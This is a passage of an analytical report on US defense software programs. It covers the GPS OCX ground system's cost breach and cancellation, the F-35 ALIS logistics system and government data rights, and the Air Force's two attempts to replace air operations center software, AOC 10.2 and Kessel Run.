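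Raytheon's inconsistent computer set-ups added to the defects. Hardware and operating system versions differed between developers, so a build that ran on one set-up often needed rework to run on another. Raytheon said the set-ups differed partly because the Air Force had asked for several tailored ones to save money on hardware.

### Forecasts that were always too early

Senior officials had access to better forecasts than the program gave them. The Pentagon sent independent teams to review OCX, and each time they predicted a later delivery than the Air Force did. The dates below, from GAO, are forecasts for completing Block 1, the part of OCX that would take over control of the satellites.

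| When the forecasts were made | Air Force's date | Independent reviewers' date |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | February to October 2016 | November 2016 to March 2017 |
| 2013 | December 2016 | February to July 2018 |
| Late 2014 | July 2019 | November 2020 |

The reviewers were also too optimistic. The Space Force accepted the software almost five years after the latest date in the table. Their advice was essentially nonbinding. In September 2013 the Air Force told the Pentagon's acquisition chief to expect a delay of only two months, and that November it ordered Raytheon to pause development because of excessive rework.

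In October 2015 the Pentagon approved a new schedule for OCX. By December, the Air Force's cost officials were projecting that the program would miss it by 47 months, according to the Department of Defense report. Air Force and Pentagon leaders agreed to plan for a 24-month delay.

### The 2016 breach of the legal cost limit

OCX then exceeded a cost limit set by the Nunn-McCurdy law, which requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when a major weapons program's unit cost rises past set thresholds. A "critical" breach occurs when the unit cost is at least 25 percent above the program's current baseline, or at least 50 percent above its original one. The second test prevents the Pentagon from avoiding a breach by approving a higher baseline. The Air Force was buying one OCX, so the unit cost was the cost of the whole program.

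After a critical breach, the law presumes that the program will end unless the secretary of defense certifies that it should continue. One condition is that the program is essential to national security, and Defence Industries' *Raytheon's OCX Offering Survives Nunn-McCurdy Breach* (2016) reports that OCX was found to meet it. Under the U.S. Code's *Sec. 2433a*, the secretary must also certify that no alternative would provide acceptable capability at less cost, that the Pentagon's cost office finds the new estimate reasonable, that the program matters more than the programs that will lose money to pay for it, and that its management can control further costs. If the program survives, the Pentagon generally has to restructure it, revoke its earlier approval and explain to Congress why its costs grew.

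The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* counts 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, 24 of them critical. The Air Force declared a critical breach for OCX on June 30, 2016. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, certified the program on October 12, when its estimated cost was $5.46 billion. Parrish's *DoD certifies GPS OCX program to Congress* reports that officials considered terminating the program but judged that unworkable because designing and fielding another ground system would take too long.

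In a root cause analysis that year, the Pentagon blamed both the government and Raytheon. It found that the schedule had been unrealistic from the start, because the Air Force needed OCX in time to keep enough GPS satellites working, and that officials had underestimated the cost of full cybersecurity. The government also lacked software expertise, and Raytheon's poor systems engineering had caused extensive rework.

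The law forced officials to defend OCX in public but did little to control its cost. The Pentagon approved another baseline in September 2018, of about $6.2 billion judging by GAO's figures for cost growth since 2012.

### Faster builds and slow repairs

The most promising change to the program came from the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial software methods. In 2016 it recommended that Raytheon adopt continuous integration, in which developers combine their code frequently and automated tests check the result. Under the older approach, a fault could go unnoticed until several teams had built on it. Raytheon adopted the new method in seven phases.

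The main benefit was faster building and testing of the software, which had taken four weeks or more and by 2018 took less than seven hours on average. Officials from the Defense Contract Management Agency, which monitors contractors' work, agreed that development had improved since Block 0.

Repairs remained slow. The schedule allowed 30 hours per defect, but by November 2018 Raytheon expected an average of 52. The monitoring agency thought complex defects might be the reason. Raytheon was taking five months to do four months of planned work, and it had used four of its six months of schedule reserve with more than two years left. During 2018 its staffing was about 29 percent above plan.

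The evidence is less clear on whether Raytheon was finding defects earlier. The company reported that the share of defects it caught in the same phase that introduced them had risen from 27 percent in Block 0 to 66 percent in the later blocks. But the Pentagon's cost office found that the rate had improved at first and then fallen from about 53 percent to 24 percent. In 2018, Raytheon also changed how it counted defects, which made it difficult to compare later work with earlier work.

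The new methods could not make up for gaps in the test environment. Automated tests check the software against its programmers' expectations of how the satellites and antennas behave, so if those expectations are wrong, the tests can run thousands of times without revealing the error. The program was also still working toward a fixed set of requirements and a single large delivery. When GAO later asked about defining a minimum viable product, program officials said that doing so that late would be "going backwards."

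In 2019 GAO warned about the schedule for testing after delivery. The program had allowed seven months, although tests of two much smaller or comparable upgrades to the existing control system had taken 11 and eight months. Officials admitted that the tests could take 14 months, partly because they might reveal problems that required new code. GAO recommended an independent assessment of the full schedule. The Pentagon refused, saying its existing reviews were sufficient. It had also waived the next formal milestone, which would normally have required an independent estimate.

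### Accepted from the factory, then connected to GPS

Raytheon's factory tests, which included a satellite simulator, showed that OCX met enough of its requirements for the government to take delivery. The government runs integrated tests with real satellites, ground antennas and receivers to check whether the system works with the rest of GPS.

GAO's *GPS Modernization* (2024) reported that OCX, the GPS ground control system, had finished some key tests but needed more before anyone could use it. According to GAO, officials processed several deviations and waivers so that the Space Force could accept the system in July 2025. The program said it had met the requirements for software delivery, which did not include system-level requirements that still had to be tested.

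One of the unmet requirements was a basic one, correcting the satellites' clocks as they drift. A GPS receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive, and an error of one-billionth of a second corresponds to about 30 centimeters. The Space Force planned to let the old control system manage the timing during the coming tests and rehearsals, but OCX could not take over the satellites until its deficiencies in this function were fixed.

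Testers then tried functions that nobody had tested before, such as moving satellites and scheduling contacts with them, and the backlog of defects grew. Some defects affected cybersecurity, satellite management and M-code. Bloomberg Law's *More Problems Found in RTX's GPS Satellite Control System* (2026) quotes Thomas Ainsworth, the acting head of space acquisition, on "extensive system issues across all sub-systems". A Space Force commander said the problems would put existing military and civilian GPS services at risk.

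Cybersecurity was unfinished too. A Pentagon test office supported accepting OCX but rated its ability to survive a cyberattack as a high risk. The office recommended that the program develop cyber requirements that testers could measure. The program still lacked them fifteen years after the contract award, although cybersecurity had been one of the main causes of its growth.

Outsiders cannot judge how serious the individual faults were, because the descriptions come mostly from officials who had recommended cancellation or were explaining it. *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), said there was not yet enough data to assess whether OCX was effective, and the office planned to classify its eventual report. An RTX spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Raytheon had delivered the system in 2025 and had kept supporting the Space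 Force afterward. That is accurate, and the government signed for the delivery. Part of OCX worked. Block 0 helped launch the GPS III satellites, and the Space Force was still using OCX for launches and early checks in April 2026. The program office blamed "contractor underperformance", but the Pentagon's 2016 analysis had found that the government performed poorly too.

The Space Force had good reason to be cautious about connecting OCX to GPS, because a faulty command could disrupt a service used worldwide. But it did not have to hand over every satellite at once. It planned a limited test with four satellites but postponed it until fiscal 2026 because the program was late. In 2019 the test director had considered starting some government tests before acceptance. Earlier trials of single functions on a few satellites would probably have exposed some of these faults while Raytheon still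 had time to redesign the software.

### The fallback that made cancellation possible

Because OCX was delayed, the Air Force paid for two upgrades to the existing control system as stopgaps. One let it command GPS III satellites, but only with the capabilities of older satellites, and the other provided some M-code functions. By April 2026 the upgraded system had become an alternative to OCX and was controlling every GPS satellite.

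That changed the decision officials had to make from the one in 2016, when they were comparing OCX with a replacement that nobody had begun to design. From September to November 2025, the Space Force studied what it would take to finish OCX or to upgrade the existing system to do the same job. It concluded that the OCX schedule carried much more risk. The Air Force's acquisition executive recommended cancellation in late 2025, but work continued while the Pentagon considered the advice. Budget documents released in April 2026 still included a planned request of about $332 million for OCX in fiscal 2027.

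OCX fits GAO's argument that Pentagon programs "fail slow", but the incentive to keep spending was only one reason cancellation took so long. GPS had to keep working, and until the stopgaps succeeded, officials could not show that anything else could control the new satellites. They mistakenly treated the old system's limits as fixed. GAO reported in 2015 that the old system could not support GPS III satellites, but a fairly modest upgrade later removed much of that problem. An equally thorough study in 2016 might not have favored cancellation, since the upgrades did not yet exist, but it would have given officials a realistic alternative to compare with OCX.

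Ordinary GPS service continues, though without the improvements OCX was meant to bring. The military has a core version of M-code but not its full functions. Civilian users are still waiting for new signals intended to improve accuracy, aviation safety and compatibility with Europe's Galileo satellites. OCX would also have calculated satellite orbits more precisely and provided stronger cyber defenses. The Space Force still cannot use all the capabilities of the ten GPS III satellites, the last of which launched four days after the cancellation.

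The Space Force says it will enhance the existing system until it meets OCX's requirements. In April 2026 it awarded Lockheed Martin, which maintains that system, a $105 million contract for related work. The Space Force bases its confidence on a decade of successful upgrades, but those delivered only part of what OCX had promised. Aviation Week's *U.S. Space Force Plans New ‘Spider’ Program For GPS Ground Ops* reports plans for a new sustainment contract starting in 2029. This is probably the successor to Lockheed's current sustainment contract, for which DefenseScoop's *Space Systems Command eyes mid-2028 for GPS sustainment upgrade contract* (2026) gives a target award date of mid-2028.

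The fallback will next have to control GPS IIIF, a family of 22 satellites that can concentrate a stronger M-code signal on a chosen region. Before the cancellation, the Space Force planned to launch the first one in fiscal 2027 and control it with a later version of OCX. Officials told GAO that a ground system would be ready for these satellites in 2028 or 2029, whichever option the Pentagon chose, so the first satellite may again reach orbit before the software needed to operate it is ready.

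## The F-35 logistics system and dependence on one vendor

The Pentagon could cancel OCX because an older system was already controlling the satellites, but it had no comparable fallback for the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which F-35 squadrons use to manage maintenance and spare parts. Lockheed Martin, which builds the fighter, also developed ALIS. The military fielded the first major release in October 2009, about seven years after development began. Squadrons were still using ALIS in 2026, although parts of it had never suited their work. It counts as a failure even though nobody cancelled it. ALIS has been hard to fix or replace partly because the government never secured all the information and legal rights it would need to do so without Lockheed.

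### How a missing record can ground a working jet

GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) describes ALIS as a set of more than 65 applications, with about 8 million lines of code, covering maintenance, supply, training and mission planning. A Pentagon official told the auditors that ALIS was one of the F-35's three major components, along with the airframe and the engine.

The pilot loads the mission plan into the aircraft from a portable memory device, which crews call the "brick". During the flight, the device also stores data on the aircraft's condition, which the crew later transfers to the squadron's server. Mechanics use rugged laptops to look up instructions and record their repairs. The squadron's server exchanges data with a national server, which connects to a single Lockheed-owned computer that serves the worldwide fleet.

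Certain F-35 parts have an electronic record of their history and remaining safe flight hours. Under F-35 policy, an aircraft may fly only if ALIS holds the record for every such part on it. Suppose a mechanic replaces a worn valve with a new one that arrives without its record. The valve works and she has fitted it correctly, but ALIS has no data on its remaining life and marks the aircraft as grounded. She can ask Lockheed to correct the record, which may take a long time, or her squadron's leaders can accept the risk and let the aircraft fly.

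The rule makes sense because a part used past its safe hours may fail in flight, but it depends on accurate records. The Pentagon's inspector general found that 213 of the 263 spare parts delivered to one site in June 2018 had no electronic record. Users at another site reported up to 400 faulty or missing records in a week, and said their leaders commonly let aircraft fly with more than 20 of them. Some users feared that people who overrode so many false warnings would eventually override a real one.

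### What users told GAO

For the 2020 report, auditors visited five of the ten US sites with F-35s, chosen to cover all three services and a mix of operational, training and test units. They heard from more than 160 pilots, mechanics, supply staff and contractors, mostly in groups, and sent questions to the other five sites. Because the sites they visited were not a random sample, the interviews are better evidence that the problems were widespread than of how often each one occurred.

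Users at all five sites reported inaccurate or missing data, inadequate training, and applications that were slow or hard to navigate. They also had trouble taking ALIS on deployments because its servers traveled in cases weighing about 200 pounds each and internet connections were often poor. Most users had given up on the training application, and an Air Force command had formally allowed some squadrons to go back to an older system instead.

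People at every site did not trust the data in ALIS, so they kept their own records outside it, which took mechanics away from repairs. Users at one site estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, or roughly the work of two and a half to five full-time employees. Multiplying that estimate by the number of sites would not give a reliable total. An Air Force site had assigned 20 people full time to track ALIS problems and press the contractor to solve them, although ALIS was supposed to reduce the number of people needed to support the aircraft.

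Three sites reported losing between 0.5 and 9 percent of their possible flight hours to ALIS problems over a year. The two lower figures left out flights that commanders approved despite a warning, and the hours mechanics spent on workarounds. The whole fleet could fly and perform at least one of its missions 59.5 percent of the time in fiscal 2019, against a minimum target of 75 percent. GAO had earlier traced the shortfall mainly to a lack of spare parts, so ALIS was probably a secondary cause. Nobody could measure its contribution properly, because official statistics counted groundings caused by ALIS as supply or maintenance problems.

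These faults arose in much the same way as those in ECSS. The F-35's requirements document described ALIS only in broad terms, and Air Force officials said the program office had relied on Lockheed to lead development. The Pentagon also put the aircraft first when money and programmers were short. By September 2019 ALIS had about 4,700 open deficiencies, and testers and users were generally finding new ones faster than Lockheed closed old ones. GAO had recommended in 2014 that the Pentagon define how well ALIS should perform. Five years later the Pentagon still had not done so, and testers could judge only whether each version was better than the last. The program office could not tell GAO how much it had spent on ALIS, which the Pentagon had once estimated would cost about $17 billion.

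### The rights the government did not buy

To maintain or change a complex system, a buyer needs its technical data, such as drawings, repair instructions and source code. The buyer also needs data rights, the legal right to use, share or modify that material. For example, a buyer may have a repair manual but no right to give it to a competing repair company.

The Pentagon bought the F-35 without securing all the data and rights it would later need. Losey (2025) reports in *Allvin* that Air Force officials now regret this because it has slowed repairs. In 2014, GAO recommended that the Pentagon list the rights it owned, the data it still needed and what that data would cost. The Pentagon agreed but had not finished by 2026, so it has negotiated with Lockheed for more than a decade without a full account of what it already owns.

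The most direct effect is on repairs. The trade publication Defense Daily reports that mechanics must contact Lockheed's representatives about questions their manuals don't cover, because Lockheed owns the data rights. In 2025 GAO found that maintainers could not repair significant corrosion without contractor support because they lacked technical data.

Squadrons also had difficulty sharing what they learned from past repairs. When a squadron could not solve a problem, it submitted a request to Lockheed through ALIS, and the Pentagon paid a fee for each request. Users at three sites said they needed to be able to search other squadrons' requests for existing answers. Lockheed thus learned from the whole fleet, while the Pentagon might pay again for a question Lockheed had already answered for another squadron.

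Opening the work to competitors was even harder. Pentagon officials told GAO in 2020 that they had struggled to get the source code for ALIS from Lockheed and did not know how much they would ever obtain. A rival company can write a new maintenance application without the old code, but it has to work out how the existing databases and connections behave, and mistakes could ground aircraft. It was also unclear who owned the military's maintenance data. In November 2019 the under secretary of defense for acquisition told Congress that many of the problems arose because the data passed through Lockheed's computers.

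The government has found the missing data expensive to buy later, though nobody has published a total. GAO surveyed all 15 F-35 installations for a 2023 report and recommended that the Pentagon reconsider which work contractors should do and what technical data the military would need to do the rest. Program officials said then that the price of data and long delays in negotiating with vendors had kept many planned maintenance improvements from starting.

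A provision in the House's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 would require the Pentagon to list the critical F-35 technical data rights it lacks and estimate their cost, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Pentagon List Of Critical F-35 Technical Data Rights*. The House Armed Services Committee presented the provision as a way to carry out GAO's recommendations. The Pentagon would have a year and a half after enactment to respond. If the bill becomes law around the end of 2026, Congress would get the estimate in mid-2028, almost 27 years after the F-35 program began.

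The Pentagon shares the blame with vendors for gaps like these. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), which examined data rights across weapons programs, found that program staff do not always plan properly for the rights they need, and that the Pentagon struggles to review what contractors deliver. The source code alone would not have fixed ALIS. Air Force officials admitted in 2020 that the Pentagon could not yet write and manage the software itself. The Pentagon also had to agree on changes with three services and many foreign customers. Missing rights explain the slow repair of ALIS better than they explain its original faults, which came mostly from vague requirements and old design decisions.

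### ODIN's new computers and old software

By 2019 three separate efforts to redesign ALIS were under way. The program office was exploring new designs, Lockheed was building cloud-based applications, and an Air Force project called Mad Hatter was writing small applications with mechanics at Nellis Air Force Base. Mad Hatter built a tool that let users search technical instructions quickly, but the tool did not connect to the working version of ALIS. In January 2020 the program office announced that it would combine the efforts, as Inside Defense reported. The Pentagon named the replacement the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN).

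When GAO reported in March 2020, officials had not agreed on what ODIN should be. Program office staff thought rewriting everything would take too long and wanted to keep some of the ALIS code. A senior Air Force official wanted to replace most of the applications. Several officials believed the government should own the new system and let Lockheed and other companies write applications for it, but the program office had not formally adopted that arrangement.

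Defense Daily's *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025* calls ODIN a government-owned system. In its budget requests, the Air Force had planned to start fielding the software in 2023 and finish in early 2025, but the start slipped to 2025. The hardware went out sooner, and DOT&E noted in an assessment of F-35 testing that squadrons were receiving ODIN computers that still ran ALIS software.

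The new hardware is an improvement. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35 jet* (2026), the old servers can weigh more than 800 pounds, while the new equipment fits in two cases weighing a total of about 140 pounds. ALIS runs about twice as fast on it. The article also describes a plan for the government to write ODIN's software so that the military keeps control of the system. Yet it reports a new $47.6 million order for Lockheed to work on both ALIS and ODIN, which includes adding functions and changing current software. Lockheed was due to finish that work in December 2026.

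Six years after the announcement, squadrons were still waiting for a full replacement. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a review of fiscal year 2025, describes ALIS as the system in use and ODIN as the one "replacing" it. DOT&E advised the program to correct security faults in ALIS before rehosting its software on ODIN. Rehosting means moving existing programs to new computers without rewriting them. It is quicker and less risky than a complete rewrite, but it doesn't give the government any new rights to the code. If much of ODIN consists of rehosted ALIS software, the military may get better equipment but remain almost as dependent on Lockheed.

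The military's records of its spare parts are also poor. The program decided in 2012 that the government would own F-35 parts not installed on an aircraft, but it failed to plan how to track them, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). *Pentagon Still Cannot Account for Billions of Dollars in F-35 Spare Parts* (D'Urso, November 2026) reported GAO's finding that official records omitted more than 17,000 parts worth at least $1.3 billion. Government and contractor inventories did not match. These property records are separate from the records that ground aircraft, but their gaps also leave the government dependent on contractors for basic facts about its own equipment.

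### What improved, and how Lockheed and the program office responded

Users at all five sites told GAO in 2020 that ALIS was better than it had been five years earlier. Data processing and downloads were faster, and users at four sites could produce reports they could not get before. From December 2015, the program issued small corrections between major releases, so users no longer had to wait more than a year for every fix.

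Lockheed's representatives argued that the company was best placed to modernize ALIS because it had developed the original. It had also spent $45 million of its own money on the redesign by the end of fiscal 2019, compared with $28.2 million for the two government efforts together. It had begun asking users for feedback, which the program office had not required in its contracts. Lockheed's case is reasonable because its engineers know the code, but they have that advantage partly because others have had so little access to it.

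The Pentagon tried to recover some money for defects in ALIS. Defense Daily's *Defense Contract Management Agency Negotiating with Lockheed Martin on Possible F-35 ALIS* reports July 2020 testimony that the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin had been discussing a repayment of $183 million to $303 million.

The program office accepted GAO's 2020 recommendations. It later said it had successfully tested the cybersecurity of ALIS and ODIN, according to a reply quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*. DOT&E agreed that the program had made progress on cybersecurity faults, but further tests in fiscal 2025 found more. During negotiations over an aircraft contract, the office said it was working with Lockheed to get the technical data and software the government needed, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Program and Lockheed Martin Look for Way Forward on Data Rights*.

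The office's current recovery plan concentrates on other problems. The office wants about $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through fiscal 2031, over half of it for spare parts and repair materials. In testimony published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program* (2026), program chief Gregory Masiello said that the support system could handle 700 to 800 aircraft, while more than 1,300 were in operation. That shortfall is a good reason to buy parts, and better logistics software would not by itself make the whole fleet ready. But GAO found that the plan does not address the military's limited access to technical data, which could hold back the maintenance improvements the plan is supposed to fund.

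### How a buyer loses bargaining power

Before signing a development contract, the Pentagon can choose between companies and make data rights a condition of winning. Once hundreds of aircraft depend on the product, the Pentagon can no longer credibly threaten to switch suppliers, because a competitor would need information that only the current supplier has, and the military would have to keep flying during the changeover. The price of the data rights then depends less on what the data cost to produce than on what the Pentagon would pay to end its dependence. The supplier need not be acting in bad faith, since it is selling something valuable that the Pentagon chose not to buy earlier.

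The buyer also becomes less able to judge what it is paying for. GAO warned in 2020 that the Pentagon was planning long contracts that would pay Lockheed according to the F-35's performance, without knowing how much ALIS affected that performance. This lack of knowledge could weaken the Pentagon's position in negotiating the terms. From 2020 through 2023, the program office paid contractors incentive fees for readiness levels that did not match the services' requirements. Poor contract design could explain those fees as easily as weak bargaining power, but better information would have made the mismatch easier for the buyer to correct.

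Air Force officials have promised to secure more rights to their next fighter, the F-47. Buying every right at the start could waste money on data that nobody uses and might discourage some companies from bidding. A cheaper approach would be to negotiate the first contract, while companies are still competing, to include an option to buy specified data later at a fixed price. Either approach requires the government to know early what it may later need to repair, share or replace. A buyer that relies on one supplier for both a product and the knowledge of how it works will lose much of its bargaining power once the product is in use, whether that product is a fighter's logistics software or an AI model that only its developer can retrain.

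## Replacing air operations center software: AOC 10.2 and Kessel Run

The Air Force has tried twice to replace the software in its air operations centers. It first gave Northrop Grumman one large contract, then turned to Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that builds software in small teams and releases it often. The need was much the same both times, so the two attempts allow a more direct comparison of buying methods than most defense programs do.

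An air operations center is the headquarters from which a commander runs an air campaign. Its staff choose targets, assign aircraft to them, arrange refueling and write the air tasking order, the schedule of every unit's flights. The Air Force has 21 of these centers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center*.

Air operations centers' standard software, version 10.1, combined 43 applications that various Air Force, Army and joint offices maintained separately. The DoD Inspector General's *A Critical Change to the Air Operations Center–Weapon System Increment 10.2 Program* (2017) warned that the increasing difficulty of integrating these applications, together with security weaknesses, would eventually make 10.1 unsustainable.

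### The AOC 10.2 contract

The Air Force chose the AOC 10.2 upgrade in 2007. It was supposed to bring 48 applications into a single system in which programmers could more easily update or secure one application. Northrop Grumman's initial contract was worth $120 million, or up to $504 million over eight years if the Air Force took every option, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Centers of Attention*. Full development began in 2013, and within three years the estimated development cost had nearly doubled.

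| AOC 10.2 costs | 2013 estimate | 2016 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Development | $375 million | $745 million |
| Procurement | $439 million | $434 million |
| Operation and support | $1,896 million | $2,396 million |
| Total | $2,710 million | $3,575 million |

The first production decision also slipped by three years, to January 2019. The inspector general found that the Air Force had underestimated the program's complexity. Other offices owned many of the 48 applications, so the program office could not change them when they failed to work together. Northrop also assembled each version of the software by hand, which was slow and caused errors. It gave cybersecurity too little priority and added staff slowly, growing from nine people to 40.

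Tests revealed these problems fairly early. In September 2014 and again in September 2015, the contracting officer sent Northrop a cure notice, a formal warning that gives a contractor a set time to correct a failure or risk termination. Northrop did not comply with either. The Pentagon removed the details of the failures from the public version of the inspector general's report, but *Northrop Air-War Planning System Soars in Price, Slips by Years* (Capaccio, 2016) reports that by August 2016 Northrop had fixed 102 urgent problems and still had 116 to fix. The contract reduced Northrop's profit by a percentage of the overrun, which evidently wasn't enough to keep the work on track.

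In November 2016 the Air Force certified to Congress that AOC 10.2 had no suitable alternative, saying that upgrading version 10.1 would cost more and take longer. Defense News' *Air Force cancels Air Operations Center 10.2 contract, starts new Pathfinder effort* (2017) reported that the Air Force cancelled the program because lawmakers had declined to shift more money to it. The Air Force ordered work to stop in April 2017 and terminated the contract on July 13. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general had made no recommendations, on the grounds that the Air Force had already restructured the program to correct the causes of its problems.

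The $745 million often quoted as the cost of AOC 10.2 was the estimate for completing development. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Air Force Cancels Air Weapons System After Sinking More Than $500 Million*, Senator John McCain said the program had actually spent more than half a billion dollars over ten years without delivering any meaningful capability. The U.S. Air Force budget document *Air & Space Ops Center 10.2 RDT&E* lists only about $163 million through fiscal 2017, probably because it omits earlier work that the Air Force paid for from other accounts.

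### The tanker-planning tool

The Air Force announced a replacement effort, AOC Pathfinder, on the day it ended the contract. In *Airmen given direct access to AOC development process*, Air Force Materiel Command promised modernized software within a year of the start, with the centers' own staff helping to develop it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that officials hoped to do the work largely in-house for a fraction of a contractor's price.

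They already had an encouraging example in Jigsaw, a tool for the operations center at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. The Air Force had worked on it with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Planners at the center had to match every aircraft that needed fuel with a tanker that could meet it at the right place and time. They did this with magnets on a whiteboard, which took six people eight hours, according to Acquisition Talk's *The story of US Air Force’s Kessel Run* (2021). If a mission changed, they presumably had to move the magnets and recheck the affected pairings.

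Jigsaw replaced the board with a touch screen and was in use less than four months after the developers took on the problem. One person could then produce the plan in three hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Forward Deployed* gives similar figures and dates the first use to March 2017, before the Air Force cancelled AOC 10.2. The Air Force Sustainment Center's *The Air Force seeks to accelerate efficiency* describes a smaller improvement, with scheduling time falling from 8–12 hours to four.

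Most of the claimed savings came from fuel. A better plan gets more use out of each tanker, so fewer tankers have to fly. Early accounts credited Jigsaw with saving 400,000 to 500,000 pounds of fuel a week, worth $750,000 to $1 million. The Sustainment Center later said that Jigsaw improved the use of tankers by 3.6 percent, which removed 1.8 flights a day and saved 180,000 gallons a week. The center's figures are consistent with one another. They imply about 50 tanker flights a day and roughly 14,000 gallons saved for each flight avoided, which is plausible for a large aircraft.

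But they don't match the earlier claim, because 180,000 gallons of jet fuel weighs about 1.2 million pounds. The early dollar figures also work out to more than $12 a gallon, several times the ordinary price of jet fuel at the time. Those figures may include other costs of flying, or somebody may have confused the units. The number of tanker flights depends on how many other aircraft are in the air, so any comparison of fuel use before and after Jigsaw has to allow for changes in the air campaign.

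The savings are therefore uncertain by a factor of at least two or three, but even a tenth of the lowest dollar figure would be almost $4 million a year, probably enough to cover the cost of a small team's work over a few months. The center at Al Udeid later used Jigsaw for every refueling mission it ran, according to Federal News Network. An Air Force official predicted that automated planning could increase the fuel savings as much as fivefold.

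### From one application to a whole system

Jigsaw did one job for one group of users who sat close together, and they could judge each version by whether it produced a workable plan. Replacing version 10.1 means making many such tools work together. If planners shift a strike by half an hour, they have to shift its tanker too. The new tanker time may conflict with another mission, and the air tasking order has to show every change. The applications therefore need to identify each aircraft the same way and use the same current version of the plan.

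The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of applications. With 48 applications, there are 1,128 possible pairs. Most pairs never need to exchange data, but programmers have to find and maintain the links between those that do. Kessel Run addresses this with the Kessel Run All-Domain Operations Suite (KRADOS), which connects applications through common streams of data. KRADOS and a second project, AppTX, which moves existing applications to the cloud, make up an upgrade called Block 20. Common data reduces the number of separate links, but the offices that own the applications have to accept the same definitions. DIMHRS failed because of a larger version of this problem, and small teams have no special advantage in solving it.

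Kessel Run moved beyond single tools. In November 2022 it replaced an older planning system, the Theater Battle Management Core System, with its own suite at the 609th Air Operations Center, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center. Jigsaw began at the same center, at Al Udeid. AOC 10.2 never replaced any system at a working center.

DOT&E's fiscal 2022 review, *Air Operations Center*, was less favorable. It found that the Block 20 software released so far "lacks sufficient capabilities to support major combat scenarios" and that the arrangements for maintenance and training were too weak to support a meaningful operational test. Software may serve well in a steady daily campaign and still be inadequate for a war with many more flights and damaged communications. Training and maintenance also matter more as the software spreads, because airmen at a distant center can't simply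 ask the programmer who wrote it.

### Fielding before testing

Block 20 went to users years before it had a full operational test. In October 2021 the Air Force moved it onto the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's rules for buying software in short repeated releases, and merged it with version 10.1 into one program. The rules required DOT&E to approve a test strategy beforehand, but it did not approve one until September 2025.

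The Air Force said it would test Block 20 once the software could carry out the center's mission in every kind of conflict. In its fiscal 2024 review, also titled *Air Operations Center*, DOT&E said that one test a year at a center using both old and new software could be enough. An independent Air Force test organization had observed two usability assessments and the use of Block 20 in a major exercise, but DOT&E found the data insufficient to judge whether Block 20 was effective.

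DOT&E had the better argument. Testing the complete mission would have been premature, but airmen were already using parts of Block 20, and testers could have examined those parts under realistic conditions. Kessel Run collected feedback from users, which is valuable, but users are most likely to report faults they meet in ordinary work. They may not find out what happens when the network fails or an opponent attacks it.

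Security is the most serious gap. Testers examined version 10.1 for cyber weaknesses in fiscal 2024 and again in February 2025 at sites that also had Block 20, but they could not collect usable data on Block 20. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes this to operational constraints, decisions about system administration and inadequate support from the program office. The Air Force had also not tested the Block 20 software supply chain, which includes the unclassified systems where programmers write code and the systems that distribute it. Frequent releases make that omission more important, because an attacker who altered the code at its source could reach the operations centers with the next update.

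The missing tests leave Block 20's performance unknown, but the delays suggest that the Air Force had doubts about it. The Air Force postponed an operational test from late 2025 to early 2026 because the system was not mature enough. Version 10.1 was still the standard software, and the program office was adding a commercial suite, C2Core Air, to it for use until Block 20 was ready. The Air Force rated one fiscal 2025 upgrade to the old software unsuitable for users and the next one suitable.

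Leadership turnover does not explain the slow progress very well. In June 2022 Kessel Run changed from a detachment with its own commander into an ordinary division, and Colonel Richard Lopez took over from Colonel Brian Beachkofski (Blumenstein, 2022, *Kessel Run welcomes new leadership*). Lopez stayed for four years, much longer than the typical manager of ECSS. He handed over to Colonel Brian Viola in June 2026, after what a senior officer called "a period of intense change" (Blumenstein, *Delivering combat advantage*). Losing experienced programmers could have done more damage than changing colonels, but it would be harder to see from outside.

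### What the two attempts can show

Block 20 is a fairer comparison for AOC 10.2 than Jigsaw, because Jigsaw was a single planning tool and AOC 10.2 was meant to integrate 48 applications. AOC 10.2 was canceled ten years after its selection, having given users nothing of consequence. In slightly less time, Kessel Run has given users useful applications and replaced an important older system in at least one center, though it has not replaced version 10.1.

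According to GAO's *Defense Software Acquisitions* (2023), Agile development, a common form of iterative development, should deliver working software in less than a year. Jigsaw easily met that standard. Block 20 supports the claim that small teams can produce something useful even when the larger replacement is late, which is a substantial advantage over a contract that delivers software only at the end. Its admirers usually make a broader claim, but Block 20 doesn't show that small teams can finish the larger job sooner.

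Even this comparison has several weaknesses. Jigsaw's developers began with a problem that was easy to see and expensive to leave unsolved, and the remaining work was probably harder. They also had a powerful customer in Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded US air forces in the Middle East and had made better use of data a priority. Small pilot projects can usually choose their staff more carefully than a program that has to support 21 centers. Kessel Run also started later, when the Air Force already knew that integration and security had been the hardest parts of AOC 10.2.

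The second attempt also relied partly on contractors. DOT&E listed Pivotal Software as a contractor for Block 20 in fiscal 2020, and larger companies work on the combined program today. The way of working therefore changed more than the choice of builder. A contractor that automated its builds and released software to one center every few months might have done about as well. Costs are hard to compare because Block 20 passed through six programs before the Air Force merged it with the upkeep of 10.1.

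The Air Force is now considering a larger role for a contractor. In February 2026, Kessel Run announced a next-generation operations center program that would add AI to speed up decisions, with a contract award planned for June 2027. The current $374 million support contract with SAIC ends that summer. The request for information calls for a prime contractor to act as systems integrator, according to Defense One's *Air Force wants AI in its air-ops command-and-control system* (2026). The Air Force had moved that role from Northrop to the program office when it restructured AOC 10.2 in 2016.

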